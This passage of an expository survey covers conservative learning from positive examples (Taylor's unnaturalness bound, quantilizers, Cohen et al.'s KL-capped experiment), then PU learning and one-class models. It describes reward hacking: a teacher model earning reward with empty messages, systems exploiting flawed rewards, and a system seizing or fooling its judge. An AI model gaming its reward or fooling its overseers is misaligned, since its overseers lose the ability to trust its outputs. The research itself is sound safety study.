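With $k = 10$, the expected cost can rise by a factor of at most 1,024. If one burrito in a million from $b$ would poison someone, at most about one in a thousand from $g$ would. With $k = 20$, the factor exceeds a million, so the bound would allow every burrito from $g$ to be poisonous.

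The guarantee depends on taking the largest ratio. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare disaster becomes far more common. Suppose $g$ produces a certain lethal burrito 1% of the time, $b$ produces it once in a billion, and the two otherwise agree. The KL divergence of $g$ from $b$ is only about 0.2 bits. Taylor's measure gives 23 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ten-million-fold increase in deaths.

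### Problems that Taylor listed

Taylor called the proposal a partial solution and listed several problems with it. One is that a strict limit on $k$ could paralyze the system, leaving it able to make only near-copies of natural burritos. Any new way of making burritos yields burritos that the old ways were unlikely to yield. Most of the differences are harmless, but Taylor saw no clear way to decide which ones are safe.

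Another problem is that costs are not really one-sided, since a single burrito could change the course of history for better or worse. Suppose half of $b$'s burritos eventually cause some enormous harm and the other half an equal benefit, so the average is zero. A system that could tell them apart could drop the beneficial half using one bit of selection, and the expected harm would become enormous. The $2^k$ bound does not apply, because benefits count as negative costs.

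Taylor considered repeated sampling a bigger issue. Many burritos from the same distribution $g$ would reveal most of $g$ itself, which could contain a dangerous message even if no single burrito did. The ratios also multiply across independent draws, so $n$ burritos at $k$ bits each add up to $nk$ bits. Twenty burritos at one bit each already have a combined factor of about a million. Taylor suggested, as a possibility, also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses $g$ may be.

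She rejected the alternative of assuming, as the size principle does, that the training burritos are drawn uniformly from some simple set. She thought this assumption was too strong. It would also favor burritos of low complexity. In the comments on the post, someone proposed looking for burritos that are highly probable given good recipes. The reply was that, under almost any distribution, these would be "small, cold, crystalline ones", because the random arrangement of atoms accounts for most of the information in a burrito. The most probable burrito is therefore very unlike a typical one.

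### The radioactive burrito

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, gives a case in which the measure favors the wrong burrito. A distant gamma-ray burst sends cosmic rays to Earth and raises the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. Every training burrito comes from this period, so $b$ includes the raised level as a property of burritos. By the time the system has to make its own burrito, the radiation has faded. No ordinary burrito now matches $b$, and Armstrong calls the unnaturalness of the feasible set infinite.

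The designers respond by giving the system more options. Some training burritos contained bits of their foil wrapping, so $b$ allows for varying amounts of metal. The system can now fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon-12 atoms, which restores the expected proportion of carbon-14. Because these burritos are feasible and $b$ gives them some probability, the measured unnaturalness of the feasible set falls.

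Taylor asked in the comments whether such burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed that they were "pretty unnatural, but not ruled out". The examples varied in metal content but not in radioactivity, so $b$ excluded every normal burrito.

Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ gives all ordinary burritos together a probability of $2^{-60}$, and burritos with nanomachines $2^{-40}$. Adding the second group to the feasible set lowers $k$ from 60 to about 40, and $b|f$ then picks an ordinary burrito about once in a million draws. But a limit of 10 bits would still block both kinds, so the system would make nothing. Taylor's question is therefore a serious one for a system with a fixed limit. Armstrong's example is a problem for a system that chooses the least unnatural option available, or for designers who keep raising the limit until the system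 produces something.

The company could have the same problem with ordinary technology. If all 200 approved answers mention a summer discount that has since ended, a truthful new answer will not mention one. A system that stays close to the examples may therefore prefer an answer that falsely offers a discount.

### Christiano's objection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned which problem conservatism was meant to solve. In one case, designers hope that the system will extend the concept "burrito" from its examples to new objects as they intended. Christiano felt hopeless about this. In the other, they have a process that can identify burritos if it runs for long enough, and they only want the system to avoid mistakes. A learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will then earn high reward by making things that fit it. Designers don't need to build in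 conservatism in this case, because the reward already encourages an ordinary learner to be cautious.

Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to account for every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the system could not seize or fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano thought the key question was how capable the judge must be. If only about 1% of burritos need judging, the judge can use 50 times the resources of the system that makes them. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than that system would probably be enough, but he was not certain.

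Christiano's second case no longer involves learning from good examples alone, because a judge that rejects burritos supplies bad ones. His objection seems right where such a judge exists and is hard to fool, but it does not help designers who have only good examples. For them, Armstrong's case supports Christiano's pessimism, because caution about the wrong feature made the radiation compulsory.

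### Quantilizers

Taylor applied the same bound to actions in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a paper for the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always taking the highest-ranked action.

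This amounts to restricting $b$ to a feasible set of probability $q$, which takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% has at most 100 times. A quantilizer also gets the most utility of any strategy with the same cap on the ratio, because it raises the probability of the best actions as far as the cap allows. But ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the factors multiply as in the burrito example.

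Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when quantilization gives the best guarantee. Suppose the designers' written reward leaves something out. If the omission can only make actions worse than they look, and the demonstrations lose at most $L$ to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most $L/q$. If the omission can make actions better or worse without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

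Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. In all three games, the quantilizers beat systems trained to maximize the flawed reward. The strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, was also substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three in which quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee.

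A commenter in Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem, but language model developers can approximate one by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. An answer must be among the $N$ samples to be chosen, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $N$, or $\log_2 N$ bits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for atypical answers to the score, because a reward model is most reliable on the language model's typical outputs. The penalty will also lower the score of a correct but unusual answer.

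### When the base distribution is biased

The $2^k$ bound limits how much a system can amplify harms that are rare in $b$, but it doesn't guarantee that $b$ itself is good. Suppose 10 of the company's 200 answers are wrong, and a quantilizer picks from the top 10% by a score that favors length. The bound allows wrong answers up to 50% of the time, and the rate reaches 50% if the 10 wrong answers are among the 20 longest. If the refund rule has since changed and all 200 answers are now wrong, the bound doesn't limit wrong answers at all.

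The learned distribution may also differ from the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful learner must give some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A reward-seeking system can then make those actions more likely while staying close to the learned model. In their idealized setting, more training data barely helps, because new simple situations keep arising.

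They tested part of this argument by training a language model to act as a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The open model Mixtral-8x7B served as both the student and the base policy. They capped the KL divergence from that policy over a whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after several empty turns the base model also assigns a high probability to more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat version.

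Ten nats corresponds to behavior that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even that share of real training conversations. So although the system stayed within the cap relative to the base model, it probably exceeded the cap relative to the people who wrote the model's training text.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It considers every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator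 efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

In Armstrong's kitchen, such a system would probably stop and ask, because the radiation would be a requirement under some plausible models and an incidental feature of the period under others. This approach would not help if the demonstrators always made the same mistake, since every plausible model would reproduce it.

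## Positive-unlabeled learning and the bias in which positives get labeled

The company's ten thousand unreviewed replies include bad ones, while its 200 approved answers do not. Nobody has marked which replies are bad, so a PU learner compares the approved answers with all the unreviewed replies and then corrects for the good replies among them. Whether the correction is right depends on how the supervisors came to approve some good replies and not others.

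Unlabeled data help with the straight-line boundaries that no learner can find from good examples alone, because common bad items will appear among the unlabeled cases. A learner can therefore choose, from all the boundaries that include every exemplar, the one that admits the fewest unlabeled items. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, credit a 2002 paper by Liu and colleagues with proving that this rule works for every class of finite VC dimension. The proof assumes that the exemplars are drawn at random from the good items and that some concept in the class is exactly right.

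### From "approved" to "good"

Most PU methods work with probabilities instead. Let $y=1$ if a reply is good and $s=1$ if a supervisor labeled it. An ordinary classifier can learn to predict $s$ from a reply's features $x$, with every unlabeled reply counted as a zero. Since supervisors label only good replies,

$$\Pr(s=1 \mid x) = \Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x)\,\Pr(y=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,\Pr(y=1 \mid x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the labeling propensity, the probability that a good reply with features $x$ gets a label. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto introduced the SCAR assumption, under which $e(x)$ is the same number $c$ for every good reply. Dividing by it gives their correction:

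$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{\Pr(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

Suppose the supervisors picked the 200 answers from 10,200 replies, of which 4,000 are good. Then $c$ is 200/4,000, or 0.05, and a reply with a 4% chance of being labeled has an 80% chance of being good. Dividing by $c$ does not change the order of the replies. As Bekker and Davis note, a classifier that treats all unlabeled items as bad already ranks them correctly under SCAR, so $c$ matters only for setting the cutoff.

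Elkan and Noto estimated $c$ by averaging the classifier's outputs on labeled examples held out of training. This works if the examples' features make them certain to be good, because the classifier should then output $c$ for each one. When the features leave some doubt, the average falls below $c$ and the corrected scores are too high. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, compared ways of estimating the share of positives in a dataset when SCAR holds. Elkan and Noto's method was off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.08 for the best method, which was Bekker and Davis's own.

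### Subtracting the hidden positives

The other standard approach builds the allowance into the training loss. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all replies that are good. For a classifier $g$, let $R_P^+$ be its average loss on the good replies when "good" is the right answer, and $R_P^-$ its average loss on those same replies if "bad" were the right answer. $R_N^-$ is its loss on the bad replies, and $R_U^-$ its loss on a random sample of all replies, each treated as bad. The company wants to minimize

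$$R = \alpha R_P^+ + (1-\alpha) R_N^-$$

but has no labeled bad replies with which to estimate $R_N^-$. The random sample is a mixture of good and bad, so $R_U^- = \alpha R_P^- + (1-\alpha)R_N^-$. Solving for the last term and substituting it gives the unbiased PU risk:

$$R = \alpha R_P^+ + R_U^- - \alpha R_P^-$$

This formula adds the loss on the positives to the loss from treating every unlabeled reply as bad, then subtracts the part of that second loss that hidden positives cause. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) credits the formula to du Plessis and colleagues. Under SCAR, the labeled exemplars give a fair estimate of both terms that involve positives.

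The minus sign allows a flexible model to make the estimated error negative. A neural network could memorize the 200 exemplars and accept only those. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and the unlabeled sample contains none of the exemplars, the first two terms are zero and the third is $-\alpha$. With 40% good replies, the estimated error is −40%, but the true error is 40% because the network rejects every good reply it has not memorized. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so training with it could push the estimate down indefinitely.

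Kiryo and colleagues proposed the non-negative PU risk, which clamps the last two terms at zero:

$$R_{\text{nn}} = \alpha R_P^+ + \max\{0,\; R_U^- - \alpha R_P^-\}$$

Those two terms estimate the loss on bad replies, which cannot be negative, so a negative value is a sign of overfitting. The clamp removes the reward for memorizing ever more confidently. But the memorizing network would still get a perfect score of zero, so Kiryo and colleagues also reverse the training step on those terms whenever they turn negative. Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced the clamp with an absolute value. This raises the memorizing network's score to 40%, so ordinary training moves away from memorizing without a special procedure. In their tests, the absolute value was about as accurate as the clamp or slightly better.

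Even without memorization, the estimate can be unreliable. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the estimate becomes unstable when positives and negatives overlap heavily, as they do when the task is to detect small changes in a stream of images.

### Why the data do not reveal the share of positives

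Elkan and Noto's correction needs $c$, and the PU risk needs $\alpha$. Either value gives the other, because the company can count the fraction of all replies that are labeled, which equals $c\alpha$. But the data determine neither value, because the same labels could come from many good replies that supervisors rarely labeled or from fewer good replies that they labeled more often. If the pile of 10,200 contains 2,000 good replies instead of 4,000, $c$ is 0.1, and the reply with a 4% chance of a label has a 40% chance of being good. With a cutoff of 50%, the company would now reject that reply.

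Under SCAR, the data put an upper limit on $\alpha$, the share of all replies that are good. Suppose 10% of the exemplars quote a certain refund rule, but only 4% of all replies do. Then 10% of the good replies must also quote it, and since these make up at most 4% of all replies, at most 40% of replies are good. The true share equals this limit only if every reply that quotes the rule is good. Methods that estimate $\alpha$ make a similar assumption, usually that some recognizable group of items is entirely positive. Within that group, the labeled fraction is $c$. The weakest such assumption in Bekker and Davis's survey is that the distribution of bad items is not a mixture that contains the distribution of good ones.

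Mansouri and Ben-David proved that not knowing $\alpha$ can increase a learner's error even under SCAR. Suppose all replies look identical to the learner, and either 90% or 10% of them are good. The learner sees the same exemplars and unlabeled replies either way, so whether it accepts or rejects replies, it will be wrong 90% of the time in one of the two cases. A learner that knew $\alpha$ would be wrong only 10% of the time. In general, if no concept in the class is perfect, no learner can guarantee an error below $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)/\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ times the best available, and some learner gets arbitrarily close to that bound. The ratio is nine in this example, and it falls to one, meaning no penalty, when exactly half the items are good.

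### How a labeling habit becomes a preference

So far, every good reply has had the same chance of being labeled. Now suppose that half of the good replies are formal and half are informal, and that the features are enough to tell with certainty that both kinds are good. The supervisors label 40% of the good formal replies and 10% of the good informal ones, perhaps because they notice formal replies more easily. The average propensity $c$ is then 0.25.

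| Good replies | Share of good replies | Share labeled | Corrected score | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 50% | 40% | 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, clipped to 1 | Accept |
| Informal | 50% | 10% | 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 | Reject |

The system rejects every good informal reply, even though the supervisors never rejected one and a fifth of the exemplars are informal. More data would not help, because the classifier has already learned the labeling rates perfectly. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system rejects any group of replies that are certain to be positive but that supervisors label at less than half the average rate.

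The ranking is also wrong. A formal reply with a 30% chance of being good has a 12% chance of being labeled (0.3 × 0.4), so it ranks above an informal reply that is certainly good.

A probability can't exceed 1, so engineers who see a corrected score of 1.6 should at least realize that $c$ is wrong or that SCAR fails. But they will see such a score only if they know the true $c$. Some methods estimate $c$ as the classifier's highest output, which here is 0.4. The formal replies then score 1 and the informal ones 0.25. Both are valid probabilities, so neither reveals the error, and a good informal reply gets only a 25% chance of being good.

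The unbiased risk has the same flaw. Suppose half of all replies are good, and count errors as before. A perfect classifier has an estimated risk of zero. A classifier that rejects all informal replies misses 20% of the exemplars, accepts the other 80%, and accepts 25% of all replies. Its estimated risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.05, so training would select it over the perfect classifier. Its non-negative risk is 0.1, so training with that version would select the perfect classifier instead. This correction works only because the classes are perfectly separable, $\alpha$ is known and supervisors label some informal replies. If they label none, both classifiers have a non-negative risk of zero.

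Hammoudeh and Lowd ran an experiment close to this last case using handwritten digits, with odd digits as positive and even digits as negative. The non-negative method misclassified 5.5% of test images when the labeled examples covered all the odd digits, and 35.1% when only 7s and 9s were labeled. The digits 1, 3 and 5 made up about 30% of the test images, so classifying nearly all of them as negative would account for most of the higher error rate.

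### Forms of labeling bias

The general assumption that replaces SCAR is "selected at random" (SAR). It allows the propensity $e(x)$ to depend on an item's features, but on nothing else that bears on its class. The name is misleading because the selection is biased. The exemplars follow the distribution of good items multiplied by $e(x)/c$, so formal replies are 1.6 times as common among the exemplars as among good replies, and informal replies are 0.4 times as common.

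Whether a positive example gets labeled often depends on its other attributes. Bekker and Davis's survey points out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on how severe the symptoms are. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of ecologists who record where a species lives. They record a location if the species is there and they can get to it, so a habitat model trained carelessly on these records might partly predict which places ecologists can reach.

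In a special case called the probabilistic gap, the propensity rises with the difference between an item's probability of being positive and its probability of being negative. For example, doctors diagnose clear cases more often than borderline ones. This bias is milder in that the labels still rank items correctly and only the cutoff is wrong, because both factors in $e(x)\Pr(y=1 \mid x)$ increase together. The formal and informal replies do not fit this case, because both kinds are certain to be good but have different propensities.

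Bias also arises when the positive class has subclasses whose proportions differ between the labeled and unlabeled positives. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) gives the example of a positive class with two subclasses in a ratio of 30 to 70 among the labeled items. SCAR can hold if the ratio among the unlabeled positives is also 30 to 70, but it fails if that ratio is 80 to 20.

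The mismatch also distorts estimates of how many positives remain unlabeled. Suppose the subclasses are easy to recognize and contain no negatives. A method that assumes SCAR scales up the labeled distribution until it equals the unlabeled one at some point. This happens at the second subclass, which makes up 70% of the labeled positives but only 20% of the unlabeled ones, so the estimate is 20/70, or 29%, of the true number. Kumar and Lambert tested five such methods on six real datasets with mismatched subclasses. The methods usually gave estimates that were too low when positives made up at least 15% of the unlabeled items.

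### Clicks in recommender systems

Clicks are probably the most familiar positive-only labels. A reader clicks on a recommended article only if the site showed it, the reader noticed it and it looked interesting. If there is no click, any of these conditions may have failed. Bekker and Davis use search advertising as an example of SAR, because an ad's position on the page affects whether people click on it.

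Suppose article A interests 20% of readers and article B interests 40%. The site puts A at the top, where 80% of readers notice it, and B further down, where 20% do. A gets clicks from 16% of readers and B from 8%. A system that treats a missing click as a lack of interest will rank A above B and keep it at the top, where it will collect more clicks. The next round of data then seems to confirm the ranking, even though more readers are interested in B.

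Dividing each click rate by the chance of being noticed recovers the true figures, 20% and 40%. A website can do this more easily than the customer-service company because it chooses and records the positions. It can also shuffle the order for a small share of readers and compare how often they click on the same article in different places. This method cannot correct for an article that the site never shows, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to scale up. The data contain no evidence about whether anyone would have liked it.

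### Dividing by the right propensity

When the labeling process is known, dividing by $e(x)$ instead of $c$ corrects the bias. In the table above, the formal replies get 0.4/0.4 and the informal ones 0.1/0.1, so both score 1. Bekker and Davis's 2018 paper gives an example of a known labeling process, a hospital with a written protocol for whom to test. The drawback is that examples unlikely to be labeled get large weights when they are. At a propensity of 0.01, each labeled example stands for a hundred positives, so a chance difference of one or two labels changes the result.

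Usually nobody knows $e(x)$, and only its product with the probability of being good can be estimated from the labels. A labeling rate of 10% among informal replies could mean that all are good and supervisors label a tenth of them, or that a tenth are good and supervisors label them all. Bekker and Davis describe an extreme case in which a propensity of 1 everywhere, combined with a classifier that predicts the labels, fits the data perfectly. That classifier treats whatever the supervisors tended to overlook as bad.

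Restricting both functions to simple formulas still leaves some ambiguity. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) assumed that the propensity and the class probability each follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of a weighted sum. They proved that the labels then determine the two curves, but not which one is the propensity and which is the class probability. In the company's case, one curve might depend on correctness and the other on formality. The labels would fit equally well whether "good" meant correct and supervisors tended to notice formal replies, or "good" meant formal and supervisors tended to notice correct ones. Furmańczyk and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the class curve has the larger weights.

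Other methods break it with different assumptions about the labelers. Shajarisales and colleagues assume that propensity changes more smoothly with the features than the class does, since an expert who labels one location will probably label nearby ones too. Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity depends only on a few features that the engineers can name, and that for every combination of those features some items are certain to be positive. With formality as the named feature, their approach amounts to estimating a separate $c$ for formal and informal replies. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which unlabeled items are positive and refitting both the classifier and the propensity. Each round also lowers the propensities slightly to keep the fit away from the extreme solution.

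Kumar and Lambert cluster the labeled positives, using the features that best separate labeled from unlabeled items, and apply a SCAR method to each cluster, so they don't have to model the propensity. In the example with subclasses, this would count the two groups of hidden positives separately and add them to get the right total. Their estimates were close to the truth on all six datasets. However, the method assumes that every kind of unlabeled positive has a counterpart among the labeled ones. The user also has to know in advance that SCAR fails, because the clustering step always returns at least two clusters.

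These assumptions are all about the labelers, and the labels alone can't confirm them. The company would do better to ask its supervisors how they chose which examples to label.

### Testing for SCAR

Correcting for a bias that isn't there can make a method slower and less accurate. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared a SCAR method with one that estimates propensities, on data where SCAR was true. On small samples of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, the SCAR method was right 81% of the time and the propensity method 72%. The SCAR method was also about five times as fast. The accuracy gap was much smaller on most of their other datasets, and on two the propensity method was slightly better.

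They therefore designed a test of SCAR. It relies on the fact that under SCAR the labeled positives look like a random sample of all positives. Since nobody knows which items those are, the test makes a guess:

1. Train a classifier to predict the labels.
2. Take the labeled items, and add the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the set is as large as the known share of positives requires.
3. Measure how far the labeled items differ from this whole set.
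4. Assign artificial labels within the set completely at random, repeat this 300 times, and measure the same difference each time.

The test rejects SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones. Teisseyre and colleagues recommend measuring the difference by taking the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for each feature and adding up these gaps. With this measure, the false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets.

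The test's ability to detect real bias varied widely. On the Segment dataset, it found the bias 95% of the time when labeling depended fairly strongly on one feature, but only 30% of the time when labeling depended on the combination of features that predicts the class. On a breast cancer dataset, the rates were 74% and 100% respectively. Finding no bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and Teisseyre and colleagues consider a missed bias worse than a false alarm. Overestimating the share of positives often produced false alarms, because negatives then enter the set in step 2. The test is also likely to miss the bias if the supervisors never label informal replies, because the classifier then has no reason to score good informal replies above bad ones, and few of the good ones may reach the set.

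### Positives unlike any labeled example

Hammoudeh and Lowd address the case in which the labeled positives may have nothing in common with the positives in the data the system will be used on. They assume instead that the negatives stay the same. Their method needs two unlabeled sets, one from the source of the labeled positives and one from the setting where the system will be used.

The first step uses ordinary PU learning on the labeled positives and the first unlabeled set to estimate how likely each item in that set is to be negative. Weighted by those probabilities, the set serves as a sample of negatives. The second step applies PU learning with the roles of positives and negatives reversed. It compares the sample of negatives with the second unlabeled set and treats items unlike the negatives as positive.

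With only 7s and 9s labeled, the two-step methods misclassified 7.1% and 8.3% of the digits, compared with 35.1% for the non-negative method. When the labels covered all odd digits, however, their error rates were 10.0% and 11.6%, about twice that of the non-negative method. In spam filtering, the methods were trained on spam and legitimate mail from 2005 and tested on mail from 2007. The best of the new methods misclassified 25% to 29% of messages, depending on the share of spam in the training data. The non-negative method misclassified about 41%, and a classifier trained on labeled 2007 mail misclassified only 0.6%. The legitimate mail had also changed, from mostly Enron employees' messages to mostly messages on a university server, so the assumption about negatives was false.

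The company could use unreviewed replies by the team that wrote the 200 exemplars as the first unlabeled set, and replies by everyone as the second. But the other teams presumably write their bad replies in their own styles, so those replies would not resemble the first team's bad replies, and the method might well accept them.

### How many labels a bias costs

Mansouri and Ben-David showed how many more labeled positives are needed when labeling is biased. Let $r$ be the smallest ratio of a group's share of the exemplars to its share of the true positives, over the groups of items that matter for choosing among concepts. Informal replies are 20% of the exemplars and 50% of the good replies, so $r$ is 0.4. Under SCAR, learning a class of VC dimension $d$ to an error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labeled positives, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under SAR it requires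 $d/(r\varepsilon)$, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The number of unlabeled items does not have to increase.

The supervisors' habit means the company would need about two and a half times as many labels, a surprisingly small increase for a bias that made Elkan and Noto's correction reject half of all good replies. The increase is small because the bound is for a different learning rule, under which the learner must accept every exemplar and otherwise accepts as few unlabeled items as possible. A handful of informal exemplars is enough to make it accept informal replies, however rare they are, and the rule doesn't require $\alpha$ or the propensities.

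This tolerance depends on some concept in the class being exactly right. A single bad reply that a supervisor approved by mistake would also force the learner to accept others like it. As $r$ approaches zero, the required number of labels grows without limit, so the bound gives no guarantee for a kind of reply that supervisors never label.

### Comparing methods without negatives

Published comparisons of PU methods have problems of their own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, tested 17 methods on four datasets and traced part of the confusion to how researchers construct their data. In the two-sample setting, the positives come from one source and the unlabeled items are a separate random sample of everything. In the one-sample setting, somebody labels positives within a single pile, and the unlabeled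 items are what remains. Removing the labeled positives lowers the share of positives in the remainder from $\alpha$ to

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{(1-c)\,\alpha}{1-c\alpha}$$

If half of a dataset is positive and half of those positives get labels, only a third of the unlabeled remainder is positive. Wang and colleagues call this change in the share of positives internal label shift. The unbiased risk estimator assumes that the unlabeled data is a random sample of the whole population. In the one-sample setting, the unlabeled data is only what remains after labeling, so the estimator subtracts more hidden positives than it contains. Labeling more positives widens this mismatch, and the accuracy of two-sample methods fell as the number of labels rose.

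The solution is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled data when computing the unlabeled part of the loss. On one version of CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of Dist-PU from 81.6% to 87.1%, moving it from tenth of the 17 methods to narrowly first. The basic unbiased method rose from 80.2% to 85.9%. But on a second version of CIFAR-10, the correction lowered Dist-PU's accuracy from 73.5% to 72.6%. No method was best in every test, and some of the early, simple ones did about as well as their successors. Most earlier comparisons used the one-sample setting without this correction, so their rankings probably understate how well two-sample methods perform.

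Researchers have also commonly chosen settings and stopping points with a validation set that contains labeled negatives, which a real user of PU learning doesn't have. Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes. The first, proxy accuracy, follows from the same algebra as the unbiased risk:

$$\text{accuracy} = 2\alpha \cdot (\text{share of positives accepted}) + (\text{share of all items rejected}) - \alpha$$

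The first share comes from the labeled positives and the second from the whole pile. The final $\alpha$ is the same for every classifier, so it can be left out when comparing them. The second substitute measures how often a labeled positive scores above an unlabeled item. It needs no estimate of $\alpha$, but it checks only the ranking, not the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues used it to select a version of the P3MIX-E method, the selected version ranked images well but classified them no better than chance.

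On the first version of CIFAR-10, selection by proxy accuracy usually gave results a point or two lower than selection by true labels. For one method, Holistic-PU, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.2%. Someone without labeled negatives may therefore be unable to match a published score that relied on them.

Both settings in the study assume SCAR, and proxy accuracy depends on that assumption. In the example of formal and informal replies, half of all replies are good, and the perfect classifier gets an estimated accuracy of 100%. The classifier that rejects every informal reply accepts 80% of the labeled positives and rejects 75% of the pile, so its estimated accuracy is 0.8 + 0.75 − 0.5, or 105%, although its true accuracy is 75%. Validation on the supervisors' labels would therefore select the classifier that reproduces their bias toward formal replies. If the company instead had somebody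 review 100 replies drawn at random from the pile, the reviewer would find about 25 good informal replies, all of which the classifier would reject.

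## One-class models and anomaly detection

If the company had no unreviewed replies, it could still train a one-class model on its 200 approved answers. Engineers and doctors usually call this approach anomaly detection. A one-class model doesn't need an estimate of how many unlabeled items are good. But its only data are the exemplars, so its shape, units and features determine which differences from them count.

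### The smallest ball around the exemplars

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit a sphere around the data. Each exemplar $x_i$ becomes a point $\phi(x_i)$, whose coordinates might be the answer's length and reading level. Support vector data description (SVDD) then finds the center $c$ and radius $R$ of a small ball that contains most of the $n$ points:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

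The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which an exemplar's squared distance from the center exceeds $R^2$. The setting $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the objective penalizes slack. If $k$ exemplars are outside the ball, reducing $R^2$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $k\delta/(\nu n)$ to the penalty. This is less than $\delta$ when $k$ is less than $\nu n$, so shrinking the ball then lowers the objective. With 200 answers and $\nu = 0.05$, the ball shrinks until about ten answers are on its surface or outside it.

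Slack helps if supervisors approved a few bad answers by mistake, but only if those answers are far from the center. Bad answers that resemble the good ones stay inside the ball. The ball leaves out whatever is unusual, so if ten of the 200 answers are informal, those may be the ten it leaves out. Bad exemplars can also harm other kinds of one-class model. According to *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of work on brain scans, detectors that work by reconstructing images can degrade significantly when as little as 3% of a supposedly healthy training set consists of diseased scans.

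The choice of units also affects which answers the ball accepts. Suppose the approved answers run from 100 to 500 words and from grade 6 to grade 12 in reading level, in every combination, with no slack allowed. The ball is then centered at 300 words and grade 9, with a radius of about 200. It accepts a 300-word answer at grade 30, because a difference of 21 is small next to 200, and it rejects a 600-word answer at grade 9. If the company records length in hundreds of words instead, the radius becomes about 3.6, and the ball rejects the grade-30 answer and accepts the 600-word one. Juszczak, Tax and Duin, in *Feature Scaling in Support Vector Data Description*, found that SVDD is sensitive to such choices and that suitable rescaling improves it.

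### When every input maps to the same point

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, let a neural network choose the features. In their method, Deep SVDD, $\phi(x;W)$ is the output of a network with weights $W$, and training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^\ell\|^2$$

The first term is the exemplars' average squared distance from a fixed center $c$, and the second keeps the weights in each layer $\ell$ small. A new item's anomaly score is its squared distance from $c$. Ruff and colleagues reasoned that the network has to extract what the exemplars have in common to bring them together, so anomalies should end up farther from $c$.

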